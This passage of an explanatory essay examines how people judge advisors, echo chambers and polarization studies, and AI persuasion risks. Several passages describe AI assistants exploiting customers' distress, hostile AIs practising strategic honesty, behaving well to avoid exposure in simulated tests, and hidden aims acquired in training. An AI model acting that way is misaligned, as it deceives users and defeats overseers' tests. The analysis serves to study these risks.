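The model also suggests that Ruth shouldn't tell the advisor what she knows, because a hostile advisor could use it against her. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, most of the assistants did exploit customers' distress or money worries. But the model assumes the advisor's knowledge is fixed. In practice, a doctor who doesn't know Ruth's symptoms can't give her good advice, so she has to weigh the risk of sharing information against the value of a better answer.

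Real manipulators are usually less harmful than the model assumes. An assistant that earns a commission on one pension product has no reason to lie about trains, and it might recommend that product to people it suits. So the rule is more cautious than Ruth would need to be if she knew what a dishonest advisor wanted.

### Where would the probability come from?

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, but Ruth would have to estimate it. She won't learn much from an advisor's record of true statements if hostile advisors practice strategic honesty.

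She could look at how often advisors of the same kind have turned out to be dishonest. Suppose authorities eventually expose 20 of every 1,000 financial advisors as frauds. That suggests an α of 0.98, but if they catch only one fraud in five, there are 100 frauds and the true figure is 0.9. On the offer she was considering, she would follow the advice at 0.98 but have no reason to at 0.9. A recent AI model has no such history, and its million copies may all be honest or all hostile, so having many users doesn't provide many independent cases.

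The right α also depends on the question. Suppose one advisor in ten is hostile but lies on only one question in a hundred. Then 99.9% of all statements are free of deliberate lies. But if the hostile advisors save those lies for questions like Ruth's pension, the right figure for her question is 90%, and she would be badly wrong to use the 99.9% average.

Screening could raise α if hostile messages look different from honest ones. Suppose nine in ten advisors are honest, and a screen blocks half the hostile ones and a tenth of the honest ones. Of every 100 advisors, 81 honest and 5 hostile ones get through, which raises α from 0.9 to 0.94. If hostile advisors stick to plain facts and the screen can't tell them from honest ones, it blocks the same share of both and α stays at 0.9.

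Tests that an AI can't distinguish from real use would be more informative. Dworczak and Smolin mention a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, in which the user can simulate a task and limit what the AI remembers, so that it doesn't know whether the task is real. A hostile AI then has to behave well even when the task is real, or risk revealing itself in a simulation. This is difficult in practice because current models often recognize tests.

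Evidence about an advisor's aims could help where its behavior doesn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. Ruth's software could then look up whether her assistant earns a commission on pensions instead of trying to infer it from the assistant's replies. Registration would work on companies that follow the rules or fear the penalty for breaking them. It wouldn't reveal an aim that the model acquired in training and nobody wrote down.

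## What is lost by shutting out unknown sources?

Ruth's software spares her from estimating anyone's honesty by blocking everyone she doesn't know. Suppose 1,000 strangers would otherwise contact her over the next few years, and 950 of them are honest. Blocking them all stops 50 manipulators and costs her 950 honest sources. If an honest stranger is worth v to her on average and a manipulator costs her H, she does better to admit them all when

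950v > 50H

or when H is less than 19 times v. The break-even point changes quickly with the share of strangers who are honest.

| Honest share | Harm per manipulator at which admitting and blocking come out even |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99 times the value of an honest stranger |
| 95% | 19 times |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 50% | Equal to it |

When manipulators use software to write far more often than honest people do, Ruth has to count messages instead of senders. In the earlier example with 95 honest messages and 500 dishonest ones, admitting them all leaves her better off only if a dishonest message does less than a fifth as much harm as an honest one does good.

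A person may gain more from limiting what strangers can persuade them to do than from blocking strangers. Suppose 1,000 strangers offer Ruth advice, 950 of them honest and 50 manipulative. Each honest stranger saves her $20 on average. Each manipulator has a one in a thousand chance of talking her out of her $400,000 pension, for an average loss of $400. Listening to all of them gains her $19,000 and costs her $20,000, so blocking them all is slightly better. But if her bank holds any payment above $10,000 until her sister agrees to it, and this keeps her losses below that amount, the average loss per manipulator falls to $10 at most. Listening to everyone then leaves her at least $18,500 better off than blocking them.

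The $20 is an average of very unequal values. Most honest strangers would tell Ruth nothing her seven sources couldn't, but a few would help her enormously, mainly when all seven sources are wrong at once, as they might be if they rely on the same AI model.

She would also find it hard to discover that her filter is too strict, since she never sees what it blocks. Suppose she believes that half of all strangers are manipulators, when the real figure is about one in 20. She would probably discover her mistake if she let in 20 strangers and checked what they told her, but she might never discover it if she blocked them all.

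When someone shuts out an unknown source, other people lose too. Suppose trying a new financial adviser exposes Ruth to an expected loss of $50 and brings her $20 in benefits, while ten friends would each gain $20 from hearing how it went. The group would gain $170 overall, but Ruth would lose $30, so she sensibly lets somebody else go first. People already distrust newcomers because cheats can return under new names. If all her friends reason as Ruth does, even an honest newcomer never gets a first client.

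### Bubbles and echo chambers

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outsiders. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear from them, often by accident, while members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust them. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might hear about every development in opera but miss that the country is sliding into fascism, even if each friend is a reliable source.

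A bubble also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Nguyen imagines a believer in the Paleo diet who trusts people partly because they believe in it too. Their agreement is weak evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached it alone, because the believer chose people who already agreed. If Ruth once dropped two advisers for doubting pension transfers, she shouldn't be reassured that the remaining seven favor them.

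Members of an echo chamber trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. To belong, they must share certain core beliefs, including the reasons for that distrust. Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of Rush Limbaugh, an American radio host who constantly attacked the mainstream media. Nguyen also believes he has seen echo chambers form around diets, exercise programs, child-rearing and academic subfields.

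Contact with outsiders can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Members of one online forum believed that a sex-trafficking ring was holding children in a pizza restaurant. One member entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captives and gave himself up. Forum members decided he was a paid actor, which seemed to them to confirm how powerful the conspiracy was.

If Ruth's filter only keeps strangers out, it creates a bubble. It would start to build an echo chamber if her assistant told her every month how many "manipulators" it had stopped and counted everyone it had blocked as one. Ruth would then be learning to fear these people, though 95% of them would be honest by the count above.

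### Warning people about the critics

People can stay loyal after hearing criticism because someone told them to expect it. Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) describes speakers who make a claim and tell listeners that they will later encounter evidence against it, but that this evidence is misleading or the speaker has already considered it. Begby calls the exploitative version "epistemic grooming", but thinks such warnings can also guide people through evidence too complicated for them to sort out alone. For example, Ruth's doctor helps her by mentioning that the frightening stories online mostly concern an implant surgeons no longer use.

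Begby also argues that listeners can be rational to respond this way. Butzer (2024) explains the argument in *Against Evidential Preemption*: anyone justified in trusting a speaker's claim is normally justified in trusting the speaker's view of the evidence as a whole, and surprising evidence should change people's minds more than evidence they expected.

Suppose critics attack 80% of bad pension funds and 20% of good ones. Criticism should then quadruple the odds that a fund is bad. But if an adviser convinces Ruth that a rival pays critics to attack every fund the adviser sells, she will expect criticism whether a fund is good or bad, so she will ignore it. She may even trust the adviser more because he predicted it.

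That last step is a mistake, because frauds can predict criticism too. If 90% of fraudulent advisers and 30% of honest ones warn their clients about critics, the warning triples the odds that Ruth's adviser is a fraud. The criticism that follows gives her no reason to regain trust in him, since both kinds of adviser predicted it.

Butzer raises a similar objection. A warning reveals that other people disagree, so listeners should become less confident as soon as they hear it. They can keep that level of confidence when the critics speak, but only because they have already accounted for the disagreement. If a passerby says that it is 2 p.m. and that others may say 4 p.m., a sensible person trusts the passerby less. A law professor's warning about television pundits can justify ignoring the pundits, but only because the listener already had reason to rate the professor above them. The same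 warning should not justify ignoring equally qualified professors.

Replying to similar objections from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, Begby offered a harder case. A listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones, and Smith warns her that Jones is unreliable. Butzer answers that the listener has still learned that a seemingly credible person disagrees with Smith. This seems right if Smith says only that Jones will object, but if Smith says that Jones has lost two professional licenses, the listener has learned something about Jones. Butzer deliberately leaves aside warnings that attack the source, which are the most like a source filter.

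### What separates a good filter from an echo chamber?

Distrust of outsiders can't be what separates a harmful trust network from a sound one, because everyone needs some. Nguyen admits to dismissing people's views on all social and moral topics if they favor conversion therapy. A German who opposed the Nazis during their rise would have been right to think that most people were untrustworthy and out to undermine true beliefs.

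Nguyen answers that echo chambers discredit people merely for being outsiders. This describes the difference well, but members can't easily use it, since they believe they have good reasons for their distrust. Nguyen imagines a hardworking teenager, raised in an echo chamber, who eagerly seeks out new sources and tests each against everything they have learned so far. The teenager still ends up trusting the echo chamber more.

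Butzer's argument suggests another test, whether people had good reason to trust insiders more before anyone warned them about outsiders. Ruth's trust in her accountant on tax passes because the accountant got five tax bills right. But the teenager's parents have also been right about thousands of everyday things, so the test works only if people ask what the insiders have been right about.

An echo chamber doesn't need a figure like Limbaugh either. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 people who wanted only to be accurate and began undecided about one claim. Some people trusted every source equally, while others trusted a source more when it agreed with them. A group counted as polarized if at least one member became more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another became equally sure that it was false.

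Without communication, groups with fixed trust never polarized, but some groups that based trust on agreement did. Communication increased polarization in both kinds of group. Together, communication and agreement-based trust increased it more than their separate effects would suggest, especially in larger groups. Ruth could therefore drift into something like an echo chamber by favoring people who seem sensible to her, even if nobody was trying to lead her there.

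A warning about methods is safer than a warning about people, because it applies to insiders too. In American and British experiments, *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content* (2025) tested warnings about language that stirs up hostility between political groups. In the American experiment, people who read such a warning were slightly less inclined to share polarizing headlines about abortion law.

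Perhaps the best way to judge a filter is to ask what would change it. Ruth would drop her accountant after a few bad tax estimates, so her trust in insiders can fall. But a stranger can do nothing to get onto her list, so in that respect it resembles an echo chamber. She could fix this by letting a few strangers answer questions whose answers she can check. However, a clever echo chamber leader could pass the same test by inviting outsiders to compete only on questions where the outsiders are sure to lose.

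*What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) notes that philosophers disagree about whether echo chambers are always bad for their members' knowledge. An echo chamber built around true beliefs may protect those beliefs well, but if it is wrong about something, its members have little chance of finding out.

### How people get out

In an echo chamber, the order in which people hear things matters too much. The teenager heard from the parents first and judged everyone else by what the parents had taught. Nguyen's remedy is a "social epistemic reboot", in which someone suspends all their beliefs and starts again, trusting every source equally and tentatively. He concedes that this may be too much to reasonably expect of people, and that members rarely see a reason to try.

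Derek Black came close to shutting out unknown sources. His father, a neo-Nazi, prepared him to lead the movement, and as a teenager Black became a star of white nationalist radio. At college, where most students shunned him, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world.

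Stevenson was kind and patient for a long time before changing someone's mind, and a manipulator who practices strategic honesty may behave the same way. A filter strict enough to keep out that manipulator would probably have kept out Stevenson too. The reboot is dangerous in an inbox full of automated persuaders because it gives each of them the same initial trust as everyone else.

### What happens when people hear the other side?

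Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured how isolated American Facebook users were in 2020 before changing what people saw. The median user got about half of what they saw from people, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 15% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side.

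The researchers then reduced like-minded content for about half of 23,377 volunteers for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Such content made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other volunteers. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically neutral sources filled most of the gap. The group also saw less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But none of eight measures of their attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

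Only about 7% of what the typical user saw was political, so the change may have been too small to matter. The volunteers still saw about 92 like-minded items a day, down from 143. Meta employees took part in the research, although the academics had the final say on the analysis and the text. The result is consistent with Nguyen's view, since members of an echo chamber would hear from the other side and remain unmoved, but people whose politics had little to do with Facebook would also remain unmoved.

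Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, tested for a backlash using sources that seemed most likely to provoke one. Over twelve days, they asked liberals to read six articles from far-right sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read six from far-left sites such as Mother Jones. The experiment had 958 participants, about a third of them in a comparison group. The readers didn't become more extreme in their policy views or more hostile toward the other party. On some issues, they became slightly more hostile toward people who disagreed with them, but this effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

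Other experiments found larger effects, in both directions. Casas and colleagues describe one by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), in which Twitter users followed an automated account that shared 24 messages a day from the other side's political elites. After a month, conservatives had become more polarized, but liberals hadn't. In a 2021 study by the economist Ro'ee Levy, Facebook users subscribed to up to four news outlets. Those who saw news from the other side became less hostile toward that side, but their policy views didn't change. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* treats the two results as conflicting.

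Both may be right, since a stream of messages from opposing politicians could easily annoy people more than news stories do. In experiments that expose people to opposing views, researchers now often write the messages to be empathetic, credible and relatable, according to *The evolving study of political polarization*, a 2026 review. This makes a backlash less likely, but it also makes the messages less like what people ordinarily see online.

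The experiment closest to Ruth's situation is probably one by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers hadn't known they were missing information. They learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their views became more moderate. Most of the change faded after they went back to Fox, and the month did little to alter their viewing habits.

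People can hold false beliefs about others without being isolated. *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers*, a 2025 British study, links mistakes about what the public thinks more to differences in political awareness than to echo chambers. Hardly following the news can leave someone as badly informed as following only one side.

### Weeks of evidence about years of isolation

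A three-month experiment can easily miss a slow change. Suppose isolation makes people's views more extreme by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months, the total is about 0.03 whether the effect lasts or a tenth of what has accumulated fades each month, and an experiment would struggle to detect it. After ten years, the total is 1.2, a very large effect, if nothing fades, but with fading it can never exceed 0.1.

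Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure effects that build up over years. They found no sign that their results depended on how long people had used Facebook, which is weak evidence against a slow buildup. But their experiment reduced like-minded content for only three months, so it tested whether a small change could undo existing effects, not whether years of such content had done harm. They also warn that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good, which they chose not to test for ethical reasons.

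The volunteers could still watch television and talk to colleagues. Ruth's filter covers both her phone and her laptop, which may be nearly all her sources of information if she rarely goes out. The experiments also measured political attitudes, which are hard to change in an election year. They provide little evidence on whether ten years behind a filter would keep someone from learning about a better hip treatment.

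Researchers can't ethically raise children in isolation to see what happens, so they depend on people like Black, who are unusual because they left.

### When fewer connections help

Some isolation can be good for a group. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with simulated scientists who had to choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Each scientist tested whichever option looked better and shared the results with their neighbors in a network. Groups with fewer links took longer to settle on an option, but more often settled on the better one.

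A simplified example shows why. Suppose the old treatment works for half of patients and the new one for 60%, but nobody knows this yet. A doctor who tries the new treatment on ten patients has a 17% chance of seeing it work for four or fewer. If nine colleagues hear about such a result before trying the new treatment themselves, they may all stick with the old one, and then they will never get the evidence that could correct them. If all ten doctors each try it on ten patients before comparing notes, the chance that every one of them sees it work for four or fewer is less than one in ten million.

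The benefit depends on people producing evidence only about the option they currently favor. In later simulations, it appeared mainly when the problem was hard, such as when the treatments were almost equally good or each doctor saw few patients. If a decision is urgent, the extra time may do more harm than the occasional mistake.

Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, studied a different kind of group, whose members discuss a claim and can also consult outside sources. The number of links and how tightly they clustered explained 96% of the variation in how well groups found the truth, and more links or tighter clustering could make a group less competent. People in such models treat every report as independent, so in a dense network they can count the same evidence many times as it comes back through different friends.

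In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts, while sparse groups did better when members copied whoever was doing best. People who all follow the advisor with the best track record are copying the best performer, so if they are also closely connected, they may all settle on the same early leader.

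*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* reports a similar result in people. In its experiment, 1,620 people tried to solve a murder mystery in which the early clues suggested the wrong answer. In networks with a strong center, people at the edges were less likely to get stuck on that answer when better clues arrived. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) describes a model in which the number of discoveries falls rapidly as members gain more neighbors, even though the group's average level rises.

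None of this helps Ruth much. The isolated doctors in the example still see patients, so each gathers separate evidence to share later. Ruth collects almost no evidence about hips or pensions herself, so blocking strangers only reduces the information that reaches her. Isolation is most helpful for a research team that works alone for a month and then publishes.

### Groups that can't trust each other again

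Groups that work apart can help one another only if they later believe what the others found. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes describes how fear of manipulation could prevent this. Ideologies that push followers to recruit others tend to grow, but they also lose people, and parents don't always pass on their beliefs. If 90% of children keep their parents' ideology, 59% of descendants would still hold it after five generations, not counting converts. If persuasive AI tutors and companions raised the rate to 99%, the figure would be 95%.

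Parents would then have good reason to worry that somebody else's AI might convert their children, and so to restrict them to approved material. Barnes thinks this could, in an extreme case, produce completely isolated ideological groups that can't cooperate or reflect on moral questions together. She cites surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in the UK and 40% in the US said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married a supporter of the other party. She judged AI persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as dangerous as more standard failures to align AI. But each family would be sensible to filter out other people's persuaders, so the groups could drift apart without anyone wanting this.

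In 2021, Christiano proposed that people should have time to work out what they want without letting competition for money and power decide the answer. Trustworthy AI systems could do the competing and keep people safe while they thought. This is difficult because people need one another's arguments to think well, but hearing those arguments also exposes them to manipulation. Christiano considered having groups separate and reflect on their own, perhaps for a very long time. But when they met again, neither group could be sure that the other hadn't decided in the meantime to deceive it.

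Dai raised a similar worry in reply to Christiano. Small communities whose members trust one another could still think together, but mutual mistrust would keep them from sharing what they learned with everyone else.

Suppose two communities separate for 30 years, and each then sees a 10% chance that the other has become hostile. As with Ruth's risky offer, if a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad before considering its source, neither community should accept it when the possible harm is more than nine times the possible benefit. Adopting a new moral outlook could easily be that risky. A few friendly meetings wouldn't help much, because a hostile community would act friendly too.

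Separation also removes a check on bad thinking. Christiano describes a community that reasons so poorly that it reaches insane conclusions. Normally, groups with more accurate views would outcompete it, but if AI systems protect it from competition, it can keep its resources and go on making the same mistakes. He still favors the idea on balance, but finds the loss of this check scary.

His suggestions for reunion are tentative, and he expects the process to be messy. Communities could share details of their history, so others could see how they reached their conclusions. Members could also join new communities whose origins both sides trust. Or everyone could agree early on not to manipulate one another, before they had reason to suspect that someone was abusing the agreement.

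A history is useful only if its owner can't rewrite it, so communities would have to set up tamper-proof records before they separated. They could also maintain some contact that leaves little room for persuasion, such as trading goods or exchanging mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A patient deceiver could behave well throughout, but each side would at least have 30 years of dealings to judge the other by.
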